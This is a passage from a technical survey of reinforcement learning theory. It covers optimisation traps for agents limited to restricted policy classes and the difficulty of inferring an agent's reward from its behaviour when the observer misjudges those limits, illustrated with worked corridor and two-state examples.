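Bhandari and Russo note that a closed class always contains an optimal policy, so closure must fail for any agent whose limits lower the best return it can achieve, including the blind agent in the corridor. Gradient ascent still finds the best $p$ in the corridor, but only because the return there happens to have a single peak.

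Bhandari and Russo relax the condition in two ways. First, if a task has a fixed number of steps and the policy has separate parameters for each step, the class only needs to contain an optimal policy, under further conditions that include a more exploratory start. The agent can learn the last step first, since nothing follows it, then the step before it, and so on. Second, if the class is almost closed, the loss at a stationary point is at most proportional to the single-step improvement that the class cannot make. In the two-state example, the class misses an improvement of 0.48, and the bound on the loss is again 5.28. A small missed improvement can therefore go with a large loss, because the agent would have gained from it at every later step.

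### Bounding the loss in a restricted class

Agarwal and colleagues bound the loss without assuming closure. Their result concerns the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. With rewards between 0 and 1, two actions and constants left out, the loss after $T$ steps is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + D\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}.$$

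The last term shrinks as the agent keeps learning. The statistical error $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ comes from estimating values from limited data and shrinks as the data grow, while $\kappa$ measures how well those data cover the features that the policy uses. The approximation error $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, multiplied by the mismatch $D$, remains. This error is the average squared error left when the agent fits the values of its actions as well as its features allow.

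Approximation error in this sense can be large even when the class contains a perfect policy. In the two-state example, if the agent otherwise goes left, choosing right once is worth −1.8 in the left state and +1.2 in the right state. An agent that must give "right" the same score in both states cannot match both values. The mismatch of 2.2 is modest, so approximation error is the main obstacle in this example.

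Older bounds for approximate value and policy iteration depend on the largest error in any state. An average error is much easier to keep small, because standard supervised learning methods are designed to reduce it. The guarantee can still be weak. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $D = 10$ and an approximation error of only 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of about 1 when the highest possible return is 10.

### Testing a change for several steps

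DeWeese and Qu propose a direct fix for the myopia. They treat a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies, which in the two-state example are "always left" and "always right". Ordinarily the agent draws a new deterministic policy at every step. In their $k$-step method, it follows each policy it draws for $k$ steps before drawing again. The gradient then depends on what happens when the agent goes right $k$ times in a row.

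| Steps per draw | Extra cost of trying "right" from the left state | From the right state | Slope at "always left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.80 | −1.20 | +7.80 |
| 2 | +0.84 | −2.16 | +1.13 |
| 3 | +0.07 | −2.93 | −1.05 |

With $k = 3$ the slope is negative, so the agent starts to go right and the trap is gone, as DeWeese and Qu find in their simulation.

They prove that wherever this method stops, a deterministic policy drawn from the learned lottery costs on average at most

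$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\, g_{\max}$$

more than the best deterministic policy in the class, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The bound shrinks exponentially in $k$ and does not involve the mismatch $D$, so it also covers agents with a poor start distribution, such as the one on the seven squares. It is a cautious bound, though. In the two-state example it equals $80 \times 0.8^k$, which rules out "always left" only from $k = 14$, although $k = 3$ is enough in practice.

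The guarantee assumes that the agent can search over every lottery on its deterministic policies and that the cost varies smoothly with the lottery's weights. A bigger limitation is that it compares the agent only with the best *deterministic* policy. The blind agent in the corridor, for instance, needs to randomise afresh at every step, which no deterministic policy does.

Computation is another constraint, because longer trials take more of it to evaluate and the number of deterministic policies grows quickly. DeWeese and Qu test a problem in which two agents on a row of seven positions can see each other only when they are close. The pair already has 576 joint policies, and the problem needs $k = 7$. In another problem, two agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and see only their own number. They receive a reward of 3 per step when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and each loses 5 for switching.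 Ordinary gradients can leave them at 0 forever, with a return of 24.2 instead of 95.8, and $k = 3$ is enough to get them out. These small problems were built to contain traps, so they confirm the mechanism but give little evidence of how often large learning systems fall into one.

### Delusional bias

Agents that learn values instead of adjusting a policy directly can miss the best policy in their class for a related reason. In Q-learning, the most widely used method of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it moves its estimate towards

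$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

A Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value among the actions in $s'$, as if the agent will take that action there. When a function with few parameters supplies the estimates, the agent may have no available policy that takes both this action and the actions its other updates rely on. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this problem "delusional bias" in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

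Their example has four states in a row. "Forward" moves the agent to the next state, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. "Stop" ends the run, except that in state 1 it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent to state 4 instead of ending the run. Two parameters determine all the value estimates. In states 2 and 3, "stop" has a fixed estimated value of 0, while "forward" has an estimated value of $0.8\theta_1$ in state 2 and $-\theta_1$ in state 3. The agent can therefore prefer "forward" in state 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in state 3 only if it is negative.

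| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum: always "forward" | 2 |
| Best in class: "stop" in state 1, "forward" in state 4 | 0.5 |
| Where Q-learning settles: "stop" in states 1 and 4 | 0.3 |

The best policy in the class needs $\theta_1$ to be well below zero, because the estimate for "forward" in state 4 is also $-\theta_1$. But a negative $\theta_1$ also raises the estimate for "forward" in state 3. The update for state 2 then copies this high value back and pushes $\theta_1$ up, as if the agent could go forward in both states. These effects balance at about $\theta_1 = -0.235$. "Forward" in state 4 then has an estimated value of 0.235, although its reward is 2, and "stop" has a higher estimate of 0.279. When Lu and colleagues left out the inconsistent updates, Q-learning found the best policy in the class. The agent's two parameters could therefore represent that policy,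 but the inconsistent updates prevented the agent from learning it.

More data or computing time does not remove the fault, since any function with a fixed number of parameters excludes some combinations of actions. Lu and colleagues also show that the fault can make the estimates grow without limit. In another of their examples, an agent trained to care only about immediate reward ends up with a higher long-run return than one trained to maximise long-run return. An observer could easily mistake the first agent for the one planning ahead.

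Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store several values for each action, each with a record of the parameter settings under which it holds. When the agent combines values from different states, it keeps only the combinations that a single parameter setting can produce. They prove that this finds the best greedy policy in the class. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the exponent grows with the complexity of the class. For 20 states and 4 actions, their bound includes a factor of $120^{2d}$, where $d$ measures that complexity. This factor is about 200 million for $d = 2$ and more than $10^{41}$ for $d = 10$. The method also needs a table with an entry for every state and action. *ConQUR* (2020) adapts the idea to larger problems by penalising updates that conflict with the agent's earlier choices, which reduces the bias but doesn't guarantee the best policy.

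### Inferring a goal from a trapped agent

Suppose an observer watches the agent stuck at "always left" in the two-state problem. Whenever the agent starts in the right state, it switches to the left and stays there. The observer knows that switching costs 2 and staying left costs 1, and wants to infer the cost $c$ of staying right, which is really 0.

An observer who assumes that the agent is an unrestricted optimiser will infer that leaving the right state at once costs no more than staying one more step and then leaving. Leaving at once costs 6, and staying one more step first costs $c + 0.8 \times 6$, so $c$ must be at least 1.2. The observer concludes that the agent prefers the left state, even though the left state costs the agent more.

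Even when we know the agent's class, the true reward is still outside the feasible reward set. "Always right" would cost $1.2 + 4.4c$, so "always left" is the best policy in the class only if $c$ is at least 0.95.

| What the observer assumes about "always left" | Inferred cost of staying right |
|---|---|
| It is the unrestricted optimum | at least 1.2 |
| It is the best policy in the class | at least 0.95 |
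| No small change to $\theta$ lowers the cost | at least −19.5 |

Only the weakest assumption, the kind used to infer rewards from gradients, is compatible with the true cost of 0. But it is also compatible with the agent earning up to 19.5 for every step it stays on the right, so the observer learns very little about what the agent wants.

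## What an observer infers when it assumes an unrestricted agent

In the two-state problem, the observer who assumed every policy was available inferred a narrower range of possible costs than the observer who knew the agent's class. An observer infers more from the agent's choice when it thinks the agent rejected more policies. This holds in every decision problem, and the proof is short when the return is written in terms of expected visits.

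### Feasible reward sets for a policy class

The expected return weights each reward by its expected visits. Written as an inner product, this is

$$J(\pi; r) = \langle r, \nu^\pi \rangle.$$

Suppose an observer sees the policy $\pi_E$ and assumes that it is the best in some class $\Pi$. The feasible reward set for that class contains every reward function under which no policy in the class beats $\pi_E$:

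$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_E, \Pi) = \{\, r : \langle r,\, \nu^{\pi_E} - \nu^{\pi} \rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi \,\}.$$

Each policy in the class adds one inequality that is linear in the reward, even if the class is complicated, such as all the policies a neural network can represent.

Now take two classes, with $\Pi_1$ inside $\Pi_2$. A reward function in $\mathcal{F}(\pi_E, \Pi_2)$ satisfies the inequality for every policy in $\Pi_2$. It therefore satisfies the inequality for every policy in $\Pi_1$, because those policies all belong to $\Pi_2$ as well. Hence

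$$\Pi_1 \subseteq \Pi_2 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathcal{F}(\pi_E, \Pi_2) \subseteq \mathcal{F}(\pi_E, \Pi_1).$$

Enlarging the policy class that the observer assumes can only shrink the feasible reward set. If the agent follows the best policy in its actual class, its true reward is in the feasible set for that class. An observer who assumes a smaller class therefore keeps the true reward but may admit extra ones, while one who assumes a larger class may exclude the true reward. Excluding it is harder to correct, because watching the agent in more environments under the same assumption only adds inequalities, which cannot bring an excluded reward back.

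In the corridor, an observer that assumes the agent has too little freedom can fail to rule out a wrong reward. An agent that sees the states plays right, left, right, and its true reward is −1 per step. Suppose the observer believes that the agent could only do this or toss a coin at every step, as the blind agent does. The true reward is feasible, but so is a reward of −3 in state 1 and +1 in states 2 and 3. With these rewards, the direct route returns −1 and the best coin returns −11.66. But an agent that sees the states would do better by moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever, collecting 1 at every step, than by going to the goal. The observer can rule this reward out only if it knows that the agent had that option.

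### The corridor under exact optimality

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the blind agent could have followed any stationary Markov policy. The blind agent chooses "right" with probability $p = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$ in every state. The observer sees the states, knows how the corridor works, and looks for rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ that depend only on the state, with the goal worth 0.

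An optimal policy can mix two actions in a state only if they are equally good there. The blind agent mixes in all three states, so the observer gets three equations for the values of the states:

- in state 1, right leads to state 2 and left back to state 1, so $V_2 = V_1$;
- in state 2, right leads to state 1 and left to state 3, so $V_1 = V_3$;
- in state 3, right leads to the goal and left to state 2, so $0 = V_2$.

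All the values are therefore 0. A state's value is its reward plus the value of the next state, so all the rewards are 0 too. The observer concludes that the agent wants nothing, even though the agent is doing its best to reach the goal.

Letting the reward depend on the action as well does not help. Metelli and colleagues give an explicit formula for the feasible reward set under exact optimality. Without the time indices of their version, it is

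$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - A(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0\},$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state and $A$ any function that is never negative. The last term is a penalty, and it applies only to actions that the expert never takes. The blind agent takes both actions everywhere, so the penalties disappear and each step earns $V(s) - V(s')$. Along any route from state 1 to the goal these differences cancel, leaving $V(1)$. A route of 3 steps and a route of 80 steps earn the same, so these rewards give no reason to hurry.

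An observer would draw the same conclusion if $p$ were 0.05 instead of 0.586, even though the agent would then take 82 steps on average. As Metelli and colleagues point out, under exact optimality it matters whether the expert plays an action, not how often.

The same happens in any environment. The expected visits of all stationary Markov policies form a convex set, and a policy that plays every action in every state lies in its interior. The return is a linear function on this set, and a linear function can reach its maximum at an interior point only if it is constant. So if an agent plays every action in every state, an observer who assumes it is exactly optimal must infer a reward that makes all policies equally good.

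### The corridor under Boltzmann models

Boltzmann models do use the probabilities. The calculation is simplest for soft-optimality, the version in which the agent also earns a bonus for acting randomly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of state values $v$, exactly one reward function makes that policy soft-optimal with those values:

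$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$, the weight on the bonus, acts as the temperature. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined. Cao and colleagues assume a discount factor below 1, but the same algebra works for the corridor without discounting, because the blind agent always reaches the goal eventually.

Set $\lambda = 1$. The reward must be the same for both actions in each state, which gives three conditions for three unknown values. "Right" is $p/(1-p) = \sqrt{2}$ times as likely as "left" in every state. The observer therefore infers that the place "right" leads to is worth $\log\sqrt{2} \approx 0.347$ more than the place "left" leads to. Starting from the goal, which is worth 0, this gives

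$$v_2 = -0.347, \qquad v_1 = v_2 - 0.347 = -0.693, \qquad v_3 = v_1 - 0.347 = -1.040.$$

The rewards follow from the formula. In state 1 it is easiest to use "left", which leads back to state 1, so that $v_1$ cancels:

$$r_1 = \log(1-p) \approx -0.88,$$
$$r_2 = \log p + v_2 - v_1 \approx -0.535 + 0.347 \approx -0.19,$$
$$r_3 = \log p + v_3 - 0 \approx -0.535 - 1.040 \approx -1.57.$$

The true reward is −1 in each state, but the observer wrongly infers that the agent dislikes state 3, which is next to the goal. The agent usually moves right in state 2, away from state 3, and the observer has to give state 3 a low reward to explain this.

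These rewards would do little harm in the same corridor, where a planner that sees the states would still play right, left, right because every extra step reduces its total reward. They would cause problems in a building where the planner could avoid state 3 by waiting in state 2. There, it would wait for eight steps, with a total penalty of about 1.51, to avoid the penalty of 1.57 for one step in state 3. The real agent would not wait more than one step.

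Changing the temperature does not correct this, because it multiplies all three rewards by the same number. Knowing in advance that the three states have equal rewards does not help either, because no common reward reproduces the policy under soft-optimality, and only a common reward of 0 does under exact optimality. The inferred rewards are also wrong for the agent's real class. A blind agent that maximised them, with no bonus for randomness, would play right about 64% of the time.

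The other Boltzmann model, in which probabilities depend on $Q^*$, leads to a worse result. The differences in value between states are the same as before, but a state's value is now the value of its best action. "Right" is the more likely action in every state, so the observer must infer that it is also the best one there.

| State | True reward | Inferred under soft-optimality | Inferred from $Q^*$ |
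|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.19 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.57 | −1.04 |

The last column gives the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The calculation needs some discounting because an agent that always plays right from state 1 never reaches the goal, so its undiscounted return would not converge. A planner with these rewards would play this way, moving between states 1 and 2 for ever, even though the rewards were inferred from an agent whose only aim was to get out.

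### Which reward changes are harmless

Some differences between reward functions have no effect on behaviour, so an observer need not worry about them. The best-known example is potential-based shaping. It picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies of an unrestricted agent unchanged. It is also harmless in every restricted class. Over a whole run, the added terms are

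$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over the start distribution. The argument doesn't mention how the agent chooses its actions, so it applies to agents that are blind, forgetful or confined to a small network. The potential may even depend on things the agent cannot perceive. And since adding a constant to the return does not change its gradient, an agent that learns by following the exact gradient would end up at the same policy, including when that policy is a trap.

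In the corridor, potentials of −3, −2 and −1 in the three states and 0 at the goal give a shaped reward of 0 for the correct action in each state, and −1, −2 and −2 for the wrong action in states 1, 2 and 3. The size of each penalty is the number of steps the mistake wastes. Shaping raises the return of every policy that reaches the goal by exactly 3, so the blind agent's best $p$ is still 0.586.

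Now change only the sizes of the penalties, to $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. As long as they are positive, right, left, right is still the only optimal policy for an agent that sees the states. For the blind agent, multiplying the expected number of mistakes in each state by its penalty gives an expected cost of

$$\frac{2-p}{p}\,w_1 + \frac{1}{1-p}\,w_2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,w_3,$$

and the best $p$ satisfies

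$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{2w_1 + w_3}{w_2}}.$$

| Penalties in states 1, 2 and 3 | Best policy if the agent sees the state | Blind agent's best $p$ | Blind agent's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | right, left, right | 0.586 | 11.66 |
| 1, 1, 1 | right, left, right | 0.634 | 11.77 |
| 1, 100, 1 | right, left, right | 0.148 | 29.4 |
| 1, 0.03, 1 | right, left, right | 0.909 | 26.4 |

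With suitable penalties for mistakes, any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 can be best for the blind agent. An unrestricted agent never makes these mistakes, so the size of the penalties doesn't affect its best behaviour. A restricted agent can't avoid them all, so it has to choose which to make based on how bad each one is. Two reward functions can therefore lead to the same best behaviour for an unrestricted agent but very different behaviour for a restricted one.

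A change to the reward is harmless in every policy class if it preserves the ranking of all stationary Markov policies. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the changes that do this are exactly potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, in any combination.

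Other changes to the reward may also be harmless within a particular restricted class of policies. For every $p$, the blind agent visits state 1 as often as states 2 and 3 combined. At $p = 0.5$, for example, it makes 6, 4 and 2 visits. A reward of −3 in state 1 and +1 in states 2 and 3 therefore gives it the same return as −1 everywhere, for every $p$. An agent that sees the states would go straight to the goal if the reward were −1 everywhere, but would never go there with the other reward function.

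### What the misspecification theorems establish

The corridor is one small example, but Skalse and Abate have proved general results about how wrong a behaviour model can be before it misleads an observer, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe a behaviour model as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes a function $f$, but the agent's behaviour comes from another function $g$. Given the agent's policy $g(r_E)$, where $r_E$ is the true reward, the observer infers some reward $\hat{r}$ that would produce the same policy under its model, so that $f(\hat{r}) = g(r_E)$. The model $f$ is robust to this error if every such $\hat{r}$ is equivalent to $r_E$, for every possible $r_E$.

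Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all stationary Markov policies in the same order.

| Observer's behaviour model | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann, from $Q^*$ | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | A wrong temperature only |
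| Soft-optimality | A wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

If the agent is exactly optimal, each pattern of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one group of reward functions with the same optimal policies, so any error about the pattern leads the observer to the wrong group. A Boltzmann policy contains more information than the observer needs to find the optimal policies, so the exact probabilities can be wrong as long as the best action in each state remains the most likely.

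That condition excludes soft-optimal agents, which can prefer a worse action if the better one leaves room for serious mistakes later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes, because missing a connection would add more time than the faster route saves.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. An agent that discounts by 0.9 behaves the same whether its reward is $r$ or $r + 0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which reward it has. But for an agent that discounts by 0.95, the added term is harmless shaping plus an extra reward of $-0.05\,\Phi(s')$ for arriving in $s'$. If $\Phi$ is −1,000 in some state, the extra reward for going there is 50. Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat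 arbitrarily. None of the models is robust to a wrong transition function either.

These results are all-or-nothing, but Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies alike, to 1. When an observer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at distance 1, however slightly the transitions or the discount factor differ.

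They also show that none of the three models is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A simple example makes this plausible. Two Boltzmann agents with tiny and exactly opposite rewards both act almost at random, so their policies are nearly the same, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Whether the theorems cover a restricted class

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by their effect on all stationary Markov policies, and they don't study agents limited to a smaller class of policies. They do consider an observer who knows that the reward belongs to a smaller set, but this restricts the goals, not the policies. Their summary of this work, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), suggests extending the analysis to more realistic models of people, such as models with hyperbolic discounting.

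Still, their definitions don't limit how the agent's real function $g$ turns rewards into policies, so "play the best policy in the class" is a valid choice of $g$. With this $g$, the corridor fails the condition for the Boltzmann model, because in state 2 the blind agent plays right, the worse action there, 59% of the time. A Boltzmann observer therefore has no guarantee of finding the correct optimal policies, and in the corridor it finds the wrong one. The 2024 version of the theorems assumes discounting, which the corridor lacks, but a discount factor just below 1 hardly changes the blind agent's policy.

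One of their lemmas gives a stronger result. If two non-equivalent reward functions lead the real agent to the same policy, no misspecified model can be robust for that agent. The blind agent behaves identically with a reward of −1 everywhere and with rewards of −3, +1 and +1, but an unrestricted agent would not. So no wrong behaviour model can guarantee that an observer of this agent learns what it would do if it could see. The correct model cannot guarantee this either, because the two reward functions produce the same data, but it at least keeps the true reward in the feasible set.

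Limits on actuation fit the theorems more directly, because they amount to a different transition function. When the van with a speed limiter is at its limit, the driver can press the accelerator, but the van won't go faster. An observer who doesn't know about the limiter thinks it would, and wonders why the driver doesn't press the accelerator. This observer has the wrong transition function, and none of the three models is robust to that error. With blindness, by contrast, each action in the corridor does what the observer thinks it does, and the observer is wrong only about which combinations of actions the agent can choose.

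The closest earlier work is *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), which concerns observers who are wrong about a person's choice set, the set of options the person is choosing from. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman et al. found such errors can be catastrophic. A policy class is a choice set whose options are whole policies.

### Choosing one reward from the wrong set

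An observer usually has to act on what it has inferred, which means choosing among the reward functions in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli compare three ways to do this when reproducing an expert's behaviour in a new environment. Best-case methods plan with an arbitrary reward function from the set. Worst-case methods find the policy that minimises the largest possible loss over a bounded part of the set. Average methods weight every reward function and minimise the average loss.

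The usual weights make all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that avoid this bias for each of the three behaviour models. They also derive a formula for the average reward function, so the observer can plan with that one function instead of searching the whole set.

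All of these methods rely on the true reward being in the feasible set, but an observer who overestimates the agent's freedom may already have excluded it. Worst-case methods don't solve this, because they consider only the reward functions still in the set. In the corridor, if rewards depend only on states and the observer assumes exact optimality, the only reward function left is zero everywhere. Every method then rates all policies as equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

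## Inferring a reward when the policy class is known

In the corridor, the observer went wrong because it compared the blind agent's policy with policies the agent could not follow. An observer that knows the agent's policy class can exclude those policies. But comparing the observed policy with every other policy in the class is often too much work, for the same reason that finding the best policy is. A common shortcut is to compare it only with policies close to it.

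### Rewards that make the gradient vanish

At the best policy in a class, the gradient of the return is normally zero. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, use this fact in reverse and look for a reward function that makes the gradient zero at the observed policy. They write the reward as a weighted sum of $q$ known features, $r = \sum_i \omega_i \phi_i$. The return is then the same weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_q$, where $J_i$ is the expected discounted total of feature $i$. The method has three steps:

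1. Fit the parameters $\theta$ to the agent's recorded actions, by choosing the values that make those actions most probable.
2. For each feature, use the same recordings to estimate how $J_i$ would change if each parameter changed slightly.
3. Find weights for which these gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} \omega_i \nabla_\theta J_i(\pi_\theta) = 0.$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the useless answer of zero for every weight. The observer accounts for the agent's limits by considering only changes to $\theta$ that the agent could have made. The observer also never has to compute an optimal policy, whereas most IRL algorithms do so repeatedly.

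In the corridor, the only parameter is $p$, and the features are the costs of a step in each of the three states. As $p$ rises from 0.586, the expected number of visits to state 2 rises at a rate of 2.91, visits to state 3 fall at the same rate, and visits to state 1 stay level. The gradients therefore cancel exactly when $r_2 = r_3$, whatever the value of $r_1$.

Pirotta and Restelli warn that the answer may not be unique when there are more reward features than policy parameters, because a policy with $d$ parameters gives only $d$ equations. One remedy they use is to prefer rewards with few non-zero weights, but in the corridor this would wrongly pick a cost on state 1 alone.

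Estimation adds its own errors. From 1,000 recorded actions, the standard error of $p$ is about 0.016. An error of that size moves the inferred ratio of $r_1 + r_3$ to $r_1 + r_2$ from its true value of 1 to about 0.76 or 1.28. Pirotta and Restelli bound the error in the weights by

$$\sqrt{2\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - (\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\right)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any feature's gradient and $\rho$ measures how widely the gradients spread in different directions. If $\varepsilon/\rho$ is 0.1, the weights are off by at most 0.10. At 0.5 the bound is 0.52, and at 1 it is $\sqrt{2}$, the largest distance possible, so it guarantees nothing.

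Tests of the method used linear-quadratic control problems with up to 20 dimensions. When the observer knew the expert's policy, a few recorded runs were enough to approximate the weights well. The method is also fast, because step 3 needs only linear algebra. With 1,000 runs in five dimensions, it took about 1.7 seconds, while an iterative version that can also handle non-linear rewards took 257 to 3,613 seconds.

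In a one-dimensional problem they also fitted the policy from data, using a linear form (the correct one), a cubic polynomial and a sum of five bell-shaped curves. The error shrank with more data in nearly every case, though one gradient estimator did not improve with the bell-shaped curves even after 1,000 runs. This is only a weak test of assuming the wrong class, because the linear policy is optimal in this problem even when richer ones are available. Assuming a richer class therefore doesn't exclude the true reward here, whereas it would for the blind agent.

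The last test was the mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The method beat four alternatives when data were very scarce and ranked in the middle when there were more. The recovered reward favoured low speeds near the goal, which made the car slightly slow to arrive. The fitted policy was linear in position and speed for each action. In the usual three-action version that means nine parameters, too few for the gradient alone to determine the weights on 49 reward features.

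### When a zero gradient is not enough

The gradient is also zero at a minimum. If the blind agent earned +1 per step, $p = 0.586$ would be its worst choice strictly between 0 and 1, because that probability gets it out of the corridor fastest. The sign of the return's second derivative distinguishes a maximum from a minimum. When $r_2 = r_3$, the return from state 1 is $(r_1 + r_2)/2$ times the expected number of steps, so $p = 0.586$ is a maximum only if $r_1 + r_2$ is negative.

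The true reward, $(-1, -1, -1)$, passes both tests, and so does $(-2, 0, 0)$. Both give the blind agent the same return for every $p$, because it always spends half its steps in state 1. A planner that can see the states would treat the two rewards differently. With $(-2, 0, 0)$ it would leave state 1 at once, but would then get the same return from moving between states 2 and 3 forever as from reaching the goal.

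The reward $(1, -3, -3)$ also passes, but this time the observer can rule it out. It gives the same return as the true reward for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, yet an agent that always plays left stays in state 1 and collects 1 at every step. "Always left" belongs to the class, so 0.586 is not the best policy under this reward. The same comparison rules out $r_1 = 0$, since staying in state 1 would then incur no penalty. The observer cannot discover this by testing only policies near 0.586.

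An agent at the edge of its policy class causes a different problem. The agent stuck at "always left" in the two-state problem stays at $\theta = 0$ only because $\theta$ cannot go below zero, and the slope of its cost there is not zero. A method that requires a zero slope would infer that the right-hand state gives a reward of 19.5 per step, when the true reward for staying there is zero. At an edge, the observer should require only that no *available* small change lowers the cost. Policies built from exponentials avoid edges because their probabilities never reach 0 or 1, but as such a policy becomes nearly deterministic, its gradient approaches zero for every reward and so reveals little about which reward is the true one.

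Curvature can also help choose among the rewards that remain. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli present an algorithm that constructs its own reward features, so the observer doesn't have to supply them. The features span the rewards that make the gradient vanish, and the algorithm picks the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy. They tested the algorithm on a taxi problem, a linear-quadratic problem and a car on a hill. In a master's thesis with the same title, Metelli (2017) reports that agents learned faster with the recovered reward than with the true one.

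However, a reward that is easy to learn from may not be the agent's actual reward. In the corridor, the true costs are in the ratio 1:1:1. If the costs must sum to 1, the curvature rule picks a cost on state 1 alone. If their squares must sum to 1, it picks costs in the ratio 2:1:1. The rule gets the sign right here but the reward wrong, and which wrong reward it picks depends on the scaling.

### What a second starting state adds

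Suppose the blind agent now starts in state 2 and has time to find its best policy from there, $p \approx 0.551$. Its expected visits to states 1 and 2 are both $1/(p(1-p))$, and to state 3 they are $1/p$. Setting the slope of the return to zero gives

$$(r_1 + r_2)(2p - 1) = r_3(1-p)^2,$$

which at this $p$ becomes $r_1 + r_2 = 2r_3$. Together with $r_2 = r_3$ from the first start, this leaves only $r_1 = r_2 = r_3$, and the sign condition makes it a cost. The observer now knows the agent's reward up to scale.

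An agent that sees the states reveals much less. It plays right, left, right from every start, so a second start adds nothing. From this behaviour an observer learns that no loop in the corridor pays, which means

$$r_1 \le 0, \qquad r_1 + r_2 \le 0, \qquad r_2 + r_3 \le 0.$$

Rewards as different as $(-1, -10, -1)$ and $(-5, 2, -3)$ satisfy all three. But we can infer from the blind agent's $p$ how the agent weighs mistakes in one state against mistakes in another, so a known limit can make behaviour more informative.

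This is compatible with the earlier result that assuming a smaller class can only enlarge the feasible reward set, because that result compares two assumptions about the same behaviour, whereas these two agents behave differently. The gain also depends on the observer knowing about the limit. An observer who assumed the blind agent was an unrestricted soft-optimal one would find no reward that fits both values of $p$, because the start shouldn't affect such an agent's policy.

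### Watching an agent learn

So far the observer has assumed that the agent has finished learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from an agent that is still improving. They assume that it follows its gradient, so that each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t \sum_i \omega_i \nabla_\theta J_i(\pi_{\theta_t}),$$

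where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. If the observer knows the parameters and the learning rates, it can find the weights by least squares, choosing those whose predicted updates come closest to the real ones. Otherwise it first fits the parameters at each stage from the agent's actions, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights until they settle.

Observing how the agent learns can keep the observer from misjudging the trapped agent's costs. Let $c$ be the unknown cost of staying in the right-hand state. At $\theta = 0.2$ the slope of the agent's cost is $3 + 2c$, so an observer who knows the learning rate and the other costs can work out from one update there that $c = 0$. An observer who saw only the agent's final behaviour, and assumed it was the best in its policy class, would infer that $c$ is at least 0.95.

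In the corridor, two updates from different values of $p$ determine $r_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + r_3$, including their sizes. Further updates add nothing, since the return from state 1 depends on the rewards only through these two sums. The reward $(-2, 0, 0)$ therefore remains consistent with every update the observer sees, unless the agent starts from a different state. If the learning rates are unknown and can change at every step, the observer learns only the direction in which an agent with one parameter moves.

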